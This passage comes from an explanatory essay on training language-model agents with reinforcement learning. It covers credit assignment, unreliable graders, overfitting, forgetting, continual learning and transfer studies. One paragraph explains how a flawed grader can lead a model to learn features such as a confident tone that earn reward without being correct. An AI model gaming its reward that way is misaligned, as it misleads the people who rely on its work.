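These methods are real progress, but the tasks used to test them are still short compared with office work. Zhang found 56 new credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, and observed that researchers had mostly tested such methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns.

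Zhang also proves that records alone may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a sales agent gives half of its customers a discount, for reasons its log doesn't include, and every customer buys. Perhaps the customers who got the discount would otherwise have left, and the rest would have bought either way. Giving everybody the discount would then raise the purchase rate by 50 percentage points compared with giving it to nobody. Or perhaps the customers who got the discount would have bought anyway, while the rest would have taken a low price as a sign of poor quality and left. Giving everybody the discount would instead lower the rate by 50 points. The log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

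To estimate an action's effect, developers can return to the moment before the decision, try the alternative, and compare the results. Zhang shows that averaging such comparisons gives an unbiased estimate, provided that everything relevant is restored. Developers can restore a sealed-off virtual computer to its earlier state, but they can't do the same with a customer who has already received an email.

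### Work without an answer key

The accounting grader could compare a profit figure with the right answer. It would have no right answer to use if the owner of the cleaning company asked whether to buy a competitor. As with a chief executive's decisions, the result may take years to appear and may depend largely on luck. Zhang lists training agents without verifiable rewards as an open problem. Intermediate steps within a task can also be hard to check. Of the 42 papers examined most closely in the survey, 32 proposed methods partly to handle steps whose correctness nobody could verify directly.

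Developers can replace the missing grader with a language model that marks answers against an expert's criteria, or with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Both make mistakes, and these matter most when the task is hard. Suppose a grader passes every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If the model gives a good answer half the time, about 95% of the answers that pass are good. If it gives a good answer 2% of the time, the grader passes 20 good answers and 49 bad ones out of 1,000 attempts, so training reinforces more bad answers than good ones. If the 49 bad answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or a long list of risks, the model will learn to produce more of that feature.

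Expert criteria now cover work in law, medicine and offices, so RL can be applied to many more jobs, but the difficulty has mostly shifted from writing a grader to establishing whether its verdicts are reliable. Zhang treats these verdicts as proxies for the truth unless somebody has calibrated them, for instance by letting the agent continue from the step in question and checking how often it succeeds. This works for a grader of half-finished code, because tests can check the finished program. Calibrating a grader of advice on buying a competitor would mean waiting for the results of many purchases, and the grader was needed because such results are scarce.

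### Memorising the level

Even with a perfect grader, an agent can earn high rewards without learning what its developers had in mind. It may learn facts about its practice environments that are false elsewhere, which is called overfitting. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the problem a precise form. They describe a family of related environments in which a context, such as the random seed that generates a game level, determines everything that varies. Zero-shot generalisation is an agent's performance in environments that differ from those it trained in, when it has had no training in them and no data from them. The agent may still use what it observes during the current attempt. The generalisation gap is

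GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test),

where R is the average reward that agent π earns, C_train is the set of contexts it trained on, and C_test is the set used to test it. If a model correctly closes the books of 90% of its practice companies but only 55% of new ones, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good, because a model that fails everywhere has one too.

This definition is stricter than Ngo's, which allows a little training on the new task. But it usually covers smaller changes, such as a new patient for a medical system or new weather for a self-driving car. An agent can therefore generalise well in this sense without being able to do a second job.

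For years, researchers commonly tested RL agents in the same environments they had trained them in, so overfitting was easy to miss. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games built to expose it. A program generates each level, varying its layout, its graphics, and where and when characters appear. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels from the full range. Agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels of a single game before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

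Another of their experiments shows that good training results can be misleading. The agents always played the same levels in the same order, and had to finish one to reach the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

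Procgen suggests more variety as a remedy. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels improved performance even on the training levels, presumably because memorising was no longer worthwhile and skills learned on one level helped on others. Larger networks also generalised better. But a program can generate 10,000 levels for almost nothing, whereas realistic simulated workplaces are expensive to build. More copies are also of little use if they vary in the wrong ways. Changing the company's name and the amounts on the invoices 10,000 times won't prepare a model for a company that keeps its accounts in two currencies. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely entirely on random generation because researchers can't control which features change, so they can't tell what an agent has learned to cope with.

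A language model begins with far more general knowledge than the Procgen agents, which had to learn to see from scratch. It doesn't need 10,000 examples to recognise an invoice in a different font. But it can still overfit, though less severely. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found that agents coped well with harder tasks in a familiar environment but improved much less in unfamiliar ones.

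### Losing old skills

A neural network stores all of its skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can make it worse at an old one. If developers train the bookkeeping model on nothing but tax returns for long enough, it may get worse at bookkeeping. Severe losses of this kind are called catastrophic forgetting. Older game-playing systems had a related problem. According to the Oxford essay, DeepMind hoped that training its system on one Atari game would help it with others, but found that this usually hindered it.

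RL causes language models to forget less than this history suggests. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They trained some copies by RL and others by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked examples, then tested all of them on unrelated skills. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the copies trained by RL had kept much more of their old ability, and their scores on the unrelated skills had hardly changed.

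The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the prompts x of the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log₂ [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)], summed over the possible answers y

Here π₀ is the model before training and π is the model afterwards. The logarithm is base 2, so the divergence is in bits. Suppose there are two correct ways to record an insurance payment, A and B, and one wrong way, C. The original model chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. RL rewards A and B equally, so it may just take probability away from C and leave the model at about 85%, 14% and 1%. The divergence is then 1.1 bits. If the model instead imitates an accountant who always uses B, it may end up at 0.5%, 99% and 0.5%, with a divergence of 5.6 bits. Both trained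 models are right at least 99% of the time, but the second has almost stopped using A, a correct method that the original model used most often.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. They worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to output, and trained a copy to imitate them. This copy forgot even less than the one trained by RL. So imitation can also protect old skills if the labels are close to the model's existing outputs. RL forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers and therefore tends to find a solution close to the original model.

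This is one of the more encouraging results for training a single model to do many jobs. Xi and colleagues also trained agents on several environments one after another and found little forgetting. But these were small models learning a few tasks. A model can also find a nearby solution only if it can already do something close to the new task. A job that requires very different behaviour would require a larger change to the model, and the relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found implies that the model would then forget more.

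### Learning stops at release

A new employee who miscodes a travel expense can be corrected once and remember the correction for years. Companies normally freeze a leading language model's weights when they release it, so correcting the model today doesn't change how it will behave in a new conversation tomorrow. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude, for example, can appear to remember its users because it stores information about past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

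Continual learning means updating a model as it works, without retraining it from scratch or losing what it has already learned. Developers have good reason to be cautious about it, because enough updates from well-meaning users could make a model forget its original training, and anyone who has tested a model has to test it again after it changes. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that researchers have worked on continual learning for years but have not made it robust enough to build into today's large language models.

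The practical substitute is better notes, like the earlier agent's file on how a client codes travel expenses. An agent can also summarise a conversation that has grown too long and continue from the summary. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are improving at both and that this could provide quite useful continual learning during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. This is plausible for facts and explicit rules, but it seems less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. The biologist who wanted to recognise macrophages on her laboratory's slides could write a page of advice, but a technician learns mainly by looking at hundreds of slides.

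Some companies do retrain models on their own work. Inc. Russia describes the start-up Trajectory, whose customers connect an openly available model to their software, collect data on its performance, and use the data to retrain it, with people in control of the process. Its customers include firms that build AI for lawyers and financiers. If the service is cheap enough, it would weaken Patel's argument that each laboratory or office needs its own expensive training process. But training still requires a usable signal of whether the model's work was good, so slow results and a lack of graders remain problems.

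Researchers at Google have gone further towards automating the updates. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that in October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented a method in which a language model alternates between "wake" and "sleep". While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep it takes no input and transfers that information into previously unused parameters, to avoid overwriting older knowledge. It then trains on examples it has generated by mixing material from different subjects. When the researchers taught a model to translate one unfamiliar language after another, ordinary fine-tuning made it forget the earlier languages, but the sleep method preserved them almost perfectly. The method also did well at absorbing facts from documents. These results are a good start,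 but learning languages and facts is different from learning from six months of mixed results in a job.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights direct access to those weights, along with some graded mathematics problems and a programming workspace. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, it withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that methods for updating weights may be closer to practical use than most people assume. That could be right, but the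 published experiments so far are much smaller and more neatly defined than a real job.

### Starting from a trained model

Pretraining has done more than any other remedy to make RL practical, because it raises the success rate enough for rewards to carry information. But general web text contains few examples of an agent using software step by step, so developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the work they want it to do. If mid-training raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt yields about 40 times as much information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives a second reason for mid-training, which is that RL then has to change the model less.

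The drawback is that somebody has to supply suitable text. RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, so if the model never asks the warehouse to count the stock again, it will never be rewarded for doing so. Finding useful behaviour that nobody has demonstrated is known as the exploration problem, which the same essay describes as far from solved. The essay describes two ways around it. Developers can try to collect human examples covering every economically valuable task, which is the task-based approach. Or they can show a model enough examples of people exploring that it learns how to explore, which is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

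### Practising how to learn

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) is the clearest demonstration of meta-learning by RL. Its Adaptive Agent (AdA) acted in a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects. Each task had its own goal and its own rules about what happened when objects came together. For example, placing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by experiment.

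During training, AdA attempted each task one to six times. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returned to its starting state but the agent kept its memory. This rewarded exploration, because an agent that spent its first attempt testing which objects combine could use the answer in later attempts. Over many tasks, ordinary RL slowly adjusted the weights until the agent could learn quickly using only its memory. The researchers kept the weights fixed when they tested AdA on new tasks.

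AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of the new tasks. AdA and human players also attempted the same 30 hand-written tasks. AdA improved about as quickly as the humans on most of them, although the humans complained of delays in the game that may have lowered their scores.

This quick learning required a great deal of slow learning beforehand. The agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. At its 7.5 steps a second, that is over 400 years of play. Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the researchers kept selecting tasks at the edge of its abilities. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than similar ones trained on 200 million. In terms of the earlier cost model, AdA had a very high initial cost and almost no cost for each further task from the same world.

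AdA's failures show how much that condition matters. The humans completed a handwritten task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA didn't. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, despite the 25 billion tasks. Similarly, an agent that had practised learning in thousands of simulated companies might adapt to a new company within days but fail during a strike if hardly any of its practice companies had had one.

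## What reinforcement learning transfers in language models

AdA learned to pick up new tasks quickly, but its test tasks came from the same simulated world as its training tasks. Researchers can look for wider transfer in language models by training a model with RL on one kind of work, such as online shopping, and testing it on another that it never practised, such as household chores. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download.

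### Harder tasks and new environments

Xi and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used five text-only environments. In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA it answers questions with the help of a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid.

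They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how often the larger model already succeeded. They then trained one copy on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. The larger model's scores on hard tasks, averaged over eight attempts at each, were as follows:

| Environment | Before training | After practice on easy tasks | After practice on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
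| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced at least 93% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. The figure was 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones raised the hard-task score further in TextCraft (to 64.0) and BabyAI (to 82.9), but not in the other three environments.

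Transfer to a new environment was much weaker. This table gives the change in the larger model's overall score, in points, after practice in a single environment:

| Practised in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
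| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the others, about 8% as much. The smaller model gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. The larger model improved in 15 of 20 pairings of training and test environments, so training in one environment usually helped a little in another, but far too little to replace training in the new one.

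The averages hide some large effects. Training in SearchQA improved performance on WebShop more than on SearchQA itself. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, but afterwards it searched for the important details. Training in BabyAI made the model worse at WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list and often failed to produce a valid action in environments without one. The same happened to a model that had already been trained in TextCraft, whose WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

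The models in these tests had no practice in the new environment, but Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score hardly changed. But the final score doesn't show how much practice the earlier training saved, which determines the cost of adding another job.

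### Which environments and training choices help

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results from a similar experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. They repeated every experiment three times.

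The original model could hardly do WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers could measure almost no loss or gain there. They therefore prepared two starting models. They gave one only 20 steps of RL in WebShop and the other a supervised warm-up, in which it imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and a sample of the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of both by RL in a single environment and tested them in the others.

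The warmed-up model's success rate fell in all 12 pairings of a practice environment with a different test environment. The lightly trained model had some much larger losses. Its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after RL in ALFWorld, and its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after RL in WebShop. For the same two pairings, Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 5.7 points in WebShop and lost 2.4 in ALFWorld. The studies used different models, settings and starting points, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. Some of the loss in WebShop may be forgetting, since the lightly trained model had only just learned to use it.

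Liu and colleagues then looked for properties of environments that went with smaller losses, and settled on two. One was the amount of information the agent had to read at each step, which they measured in characters. The other was the difficulty of planning, which they measured by the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column here is the average change in the warmed-up model's success in the other three environments:

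| Practised in | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Change elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same order, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. Models may also lose less elsewhere simply because they learn less in training. Training in SciWorld improved performance there by only 20 points, compared with 61 for ALFWorld. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a model in Sokoban for twice as long. Its improvement in Sokoban rose from 36 to 68 points, and its average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. How much a model learns therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain the whole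 difference.

Realism didn't seem to improve transfer. SciWorld's tasks are much like ALFWorld's, but success in SciWorld held up better after training in Sokoban (13.0%) than in ALFWorld (10.0%). This gives some support to Barnett and colleagues' idea that an obscure programming task can be worth training on even if no employer needs it done. It is also a warning to companies that pay a lot for faithful copies of office software, if they hope the skills will carry over to other work.

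The researchers tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read. In ALFWorld, for example, they might mention a monitor in the room and include the shopping page on its screen. They did this in half of the training attempts and left the goals and rewards unchanged. Average success in other environments rose in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 5 points. In the best case, the lightly trained model practised in Sokoban and then succeeded in 24.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.0% without the added text. This improvement is easy to make, and it is better evidence than the ranking of four environments. However, it mostly reduced the damage that RL did to performance in other environments. Only one of 15 scores in unpractised environments was higher than before the RL began.

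Having the model write out its reasoning before each action made a larger difference. After RL in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it had reasoned this way, and in 1.0% if it hadn't. Reasoning did not reliably help in the training environment, and the lightly trained model did slightly better in ALFWorld without it (77% compared with 73%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that acts immediately can learn shortcuts that are good enough for its training environment but useless elsewhere. Reasoning did not always improve transfer, though, and models trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

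### What a supervised warm-up protects

The two starting models also show what the warm-up did. These are their success rates before and after RL in a different environment:

| RL in | Tested in | Did the warm-up cover the test environment? | Lightly trained model | Warmed-up model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
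| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up protected skills in the environments it covered. The WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, both successful and failed, so the protection can't have come from copying an expert. Liu and colleagues think exposure to how an environment works was enough to fix that knowledge more firmly in the model.

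The explanation for the harm in Sokoban is less certain. Liu and colleagues think that a warm-up strengthens what it covers at the expense of what it leaves out. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that imitation can move a model a long way from its original behaviour. But the warm-up didn't lower the Sokoban score by itself. The model scored 14.1% immediately afterwards, slightly more than the lightly trained one. The loss appeared only after further RL, so a test between the two stages would have missed it. Sokoban was the only environment the warm-up didn't cover, and the losses were about five points from a low starting score, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of protection.

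This suggests that if a company mid-trains a model on accounting and law before RL, the model could more easily lose skills left out of that training, perhaps in negotiation or logistics. Liu and colleagues recommend a broad mixture of training data when nobody knows what work the model will have to do.

### Training across several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) applied an idea like AdA's to a language model, Qwen3-4B. The model makes up to three consecutive attempts at each task, rather than many independent attempts as in ordinary RL. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and it can read its reflections and earlier attempts when it tries again.

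The reward for a later success also counts towards the earlier attempts. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the three attempts, the credit for the first is

G₁ = r₁ + 0.6 r₂ + 0.36 r₃

If the agent fails twice and then succeeds with a reward of 1, the first attempt receives credit of 0.36 and the second 0.6. Ordinary RL would give both zero. A failed attempt that uncovers useful information can therefore become more likely.

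ALFWorld has six types of task. Jiang and colleagues trained on four of them and kept the other two for testing. The success rates were:

| Task type | Included in training? | Prompting only | Ordinary RL | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | Yes | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine under a light | Yes | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
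| Cool and place | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick up two and place | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Both methods transferred to the two unpractised task types. Ordinary RL raised success by about 15 points on each, and meta-RL raised it by 38 and 29 points. However, these tasks are set in a familiar house, and cooling an object and putting it somewhere is very similar to heating one. This is therefore much closer to Xi and colleagues' easy-to-hard transfer than to a move from ALFWorld to WebShop.

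The benefit of meta-RL depends heavily on having another try. On WebShop, the meta-RL agent succeeded on its first attempt 67.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best ordinary RL method. With three attempts, it reached 89.1%, compared with 75.2%. Minesweeper showed the same reversal. If the ALFWorld scores also allow three attempts, some of the advantage there comes from the retries. An agent that can test a spreadsheet formula and fix it would benefit more from this kind of training than one that has a single chance to reply to an angry customer.

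Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could read between attempts. On Minesweeper, it succeeded 69.5% of the time with a record of its earlier attempts, 74.4% with the record and its reflections, and 80.5% with the reflections alone. This agrees with the earlier point that an explanation is more useful than a log to agents that keep notes. Training took about twice as long as with ordinary RL, because the agent can't begin its second attempt until it has finished the first.

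### Imitation compared with RL

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. The models trained by RL coped with the changes, while those trained by imitation seemed to have memorised the original rules and did badly under new ones. Some imitation was still needed before RL, to make the format of the model's answers stable enough for RL to improve them.

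Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made the comparison stricter by using the same mathematics problems for imitation and RL. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested them on science, medicine and everyday knowledge. Imitation came close to RL at mathematics. On MATH500, a standard set of problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.2% after imitation and 71.4% after RL. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after imitation, and only to 76.1% after RL.

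In this larger model, RL mainly avoided damaging general abilities, and scores on the other four general tests rose by about 1 to 4 points. The smaller model's CommonsenseQA score rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after RL on mathematics. Each question has five possible answers, so the model was scoring no better than chance before RL. RL may have taught it to answer multiple-choice questions using knowledge it already had, which is useful but different from learning everyday facts by doing mathematics.

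Later work has weakened the contrast in Chu and colleagues' title. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, proposes narrowing the gap with RL by choosing the examples for imitation more carefully. It also notes that imitating a stronger model's answers can match or beat RL in some cases. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, imitating well-chosen examples caused less forgetting than RL. The results of imitation therefore depend heavily on the choice of examples, so a comparison using one set can't establish what imitation does in general.

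The title's claim about RL also needs qualifying. Liu and colleagues trained models with RL, and the models got worse in nearly every environment they hadn't practised in. Chu and colleagues changed the rules and appearance of a task the model had practised, which is a smaller change than moving from a household to an online shop. RL seems to generalise well to variations of a practised task but poorly to new environments.

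### Switching features off and on

Shi and colleagues also looked inside their models for the cause of the transfer. They used a sparse crosscoder, an additional network that describes the internal activity of several models using one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can measure and adjust separately, and only a few are active at any moment. The shared list lets researchers compare how active the same feature is in different models. Imitation created many features that were almost unique to the newly trained model and discarded some old ones, while RL mostly kept the original features and changed how strongly they contributed.

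To find the features behind the transfer, the researchers took questions that the original model had answered wrongly and the RL model correctly, drawn from five general tests. For each test they listed the features that were much more active in the RL model, then kept only those on all five lists. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

They then switched these features off in the RL models by setting their activity to zero. Depending on the test and the model, this made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the questions they had previously got right. Next, they switched the features on in the original models by fixing their activity at a high value. The original models answered between 12.5% and 56% of the questions correctly without any further training. The effects also appeared on two tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features.

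Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge and that RL strengthened a small set of general-purpose features that put it to use. The experiments do show that the features affect the answers and aren't merely correlated with them. But the effect is less clear than the results suggest. The RL models started with all of these questions right and the original models with all of them wrong, so the RL models' scores could only fall and the original models' could only rise. If a model abandons a wrong answer to a question with four options and picks at random from the other three, it will be right a third of the time. Nine of the ten improvements were 40% or less, so a disturbance that merely made the model change its answer could account for much of them. It couldn't easily account for the tenth, an improvement of 56% by the larger model on science questions.

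### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already argued that RL draws out what pretraining put in. Their method was to give the original model many more attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, which is the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

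pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the original model scores 16% on average and the RL model 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the original model is almost certain to solve A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it scores 96% on average, while the RL model scores 50%.

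Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the success rate with 256 attempts steadily fell.

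With so many attempts, a model might get a numerical answer right by luck. The researchers therefore read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Probability measurements also showed that the RL model's solutions were among those the original model was already most likely to write. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, a process called distillation, could solve problems it could not solve before.

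Even if Yue and colleagues are right, drawing out ability may be very valuable. With each of the six RL algorithms they tried, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the original model's with 256 attempts, so there is a lot of ability left to draw out. An employer also can't use a correct answer that turns up once in 100 attempts unless somebody can tell which one it is, so for the employer's purposes, a model whose success rate rises from 2% to 90% has learned to do the task.

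Whether RL adds anything new also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is roughly 0.02%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but pass@256 would show a large new ability. The problems Yue and colleagues tested each needed only one written solution, and they suggest that RL might achieve more in long interactions with an environment.

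They also left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. It also cites work that reaches more favourable conclusions about RL by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer. The disagreement is therefore partly about training methods and partly about whether to assess the reasoning or only the answer.

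Cai and colleagues' own experiments support Yue and colleagues' conclusion about ordinary RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered pass@256 on mathematics tests by an average of 0.5 points. Their explanation is that during RL a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and it would have to learn from those problems to extend its range.

Their remedy adds a small amount of imitation before RL. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve and those slightly too hard for it. A stronger model wrote solutions to 10 of each, the weaker model imitated them, and RL followed on a wider set of problems. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the original model's.

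This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. They had found that distillation expands a model's range, and the new ideas here may have come from the teacher. But three rounds supplied only about 60 worked solutions, and the model improved on different problems. A few examples may therefore be enough for RL to build on. That would help the task-based approach, because developers wouldn't have to demonstrate every task in full. They would still need a teacher that can do the work, which is a problem for jobs that no AI can do yet and few people can explain.

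### From small models to the largest

These results can be used to form hypotheses about the largest systems, but not to estimate how much will transfer in them. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 in 2020. Some of the small models started with success rates close to zero, so part of what they learned was presumably how to use the environment at all. A leading model that can already search a website and follow a format has less of this to learn, and may also lose less in training.

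The larger difference is in the variety of training environments. Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues usually trained a model in one environment and tested it in three or four others, whereas OpenAI has reportedly bought copies of hundreds of websites. Variety on that scale could matter a great deal, as it did in Procgen. Weak transfer from one environment is therefore little evidence about transfer from a thousand, and these experiments don't test Barnett and colleagues' prediction that thousands of varied environments will produce a fast learner. Xi and colleagues did train one model in all five of their environments, and it did well in all of them, but they then had no new environment to test it in.

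Some of the findings should hold for models of any size. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always fails, although a stronger model will fail only on harder tasks. Any model can also earn rewards by relying on a convenience of its training environment, as the BabyAI agent relied on its list of actions. A larger model may recover more easily when the convenience is removed, but developers would have to test this.

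The direct way to find out what transfers would be to leave a job out of a leading model's training and then test the model on it, as in the test that distinguishes coverage from breadth. Only the company that trains the model can do this, and it has a commercial reason to include the job. Outside researchers can only test the finished model on tasks its developers probably didn't think of.

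## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and on running a business

Researchers can test a model on tasks its developers didn't think of by inventing tasks and keeping them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has done this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games. Other researchers have tested AI on paid professional work, which is more familiar but closer to what employers want. A few companies have let AI run small businesses.

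### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, all made by the Foundation's own designers. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from books doesn't help much. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together.

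Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. This is what the Foundation means when it claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

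The score for each completed level is

S = (h / a)²

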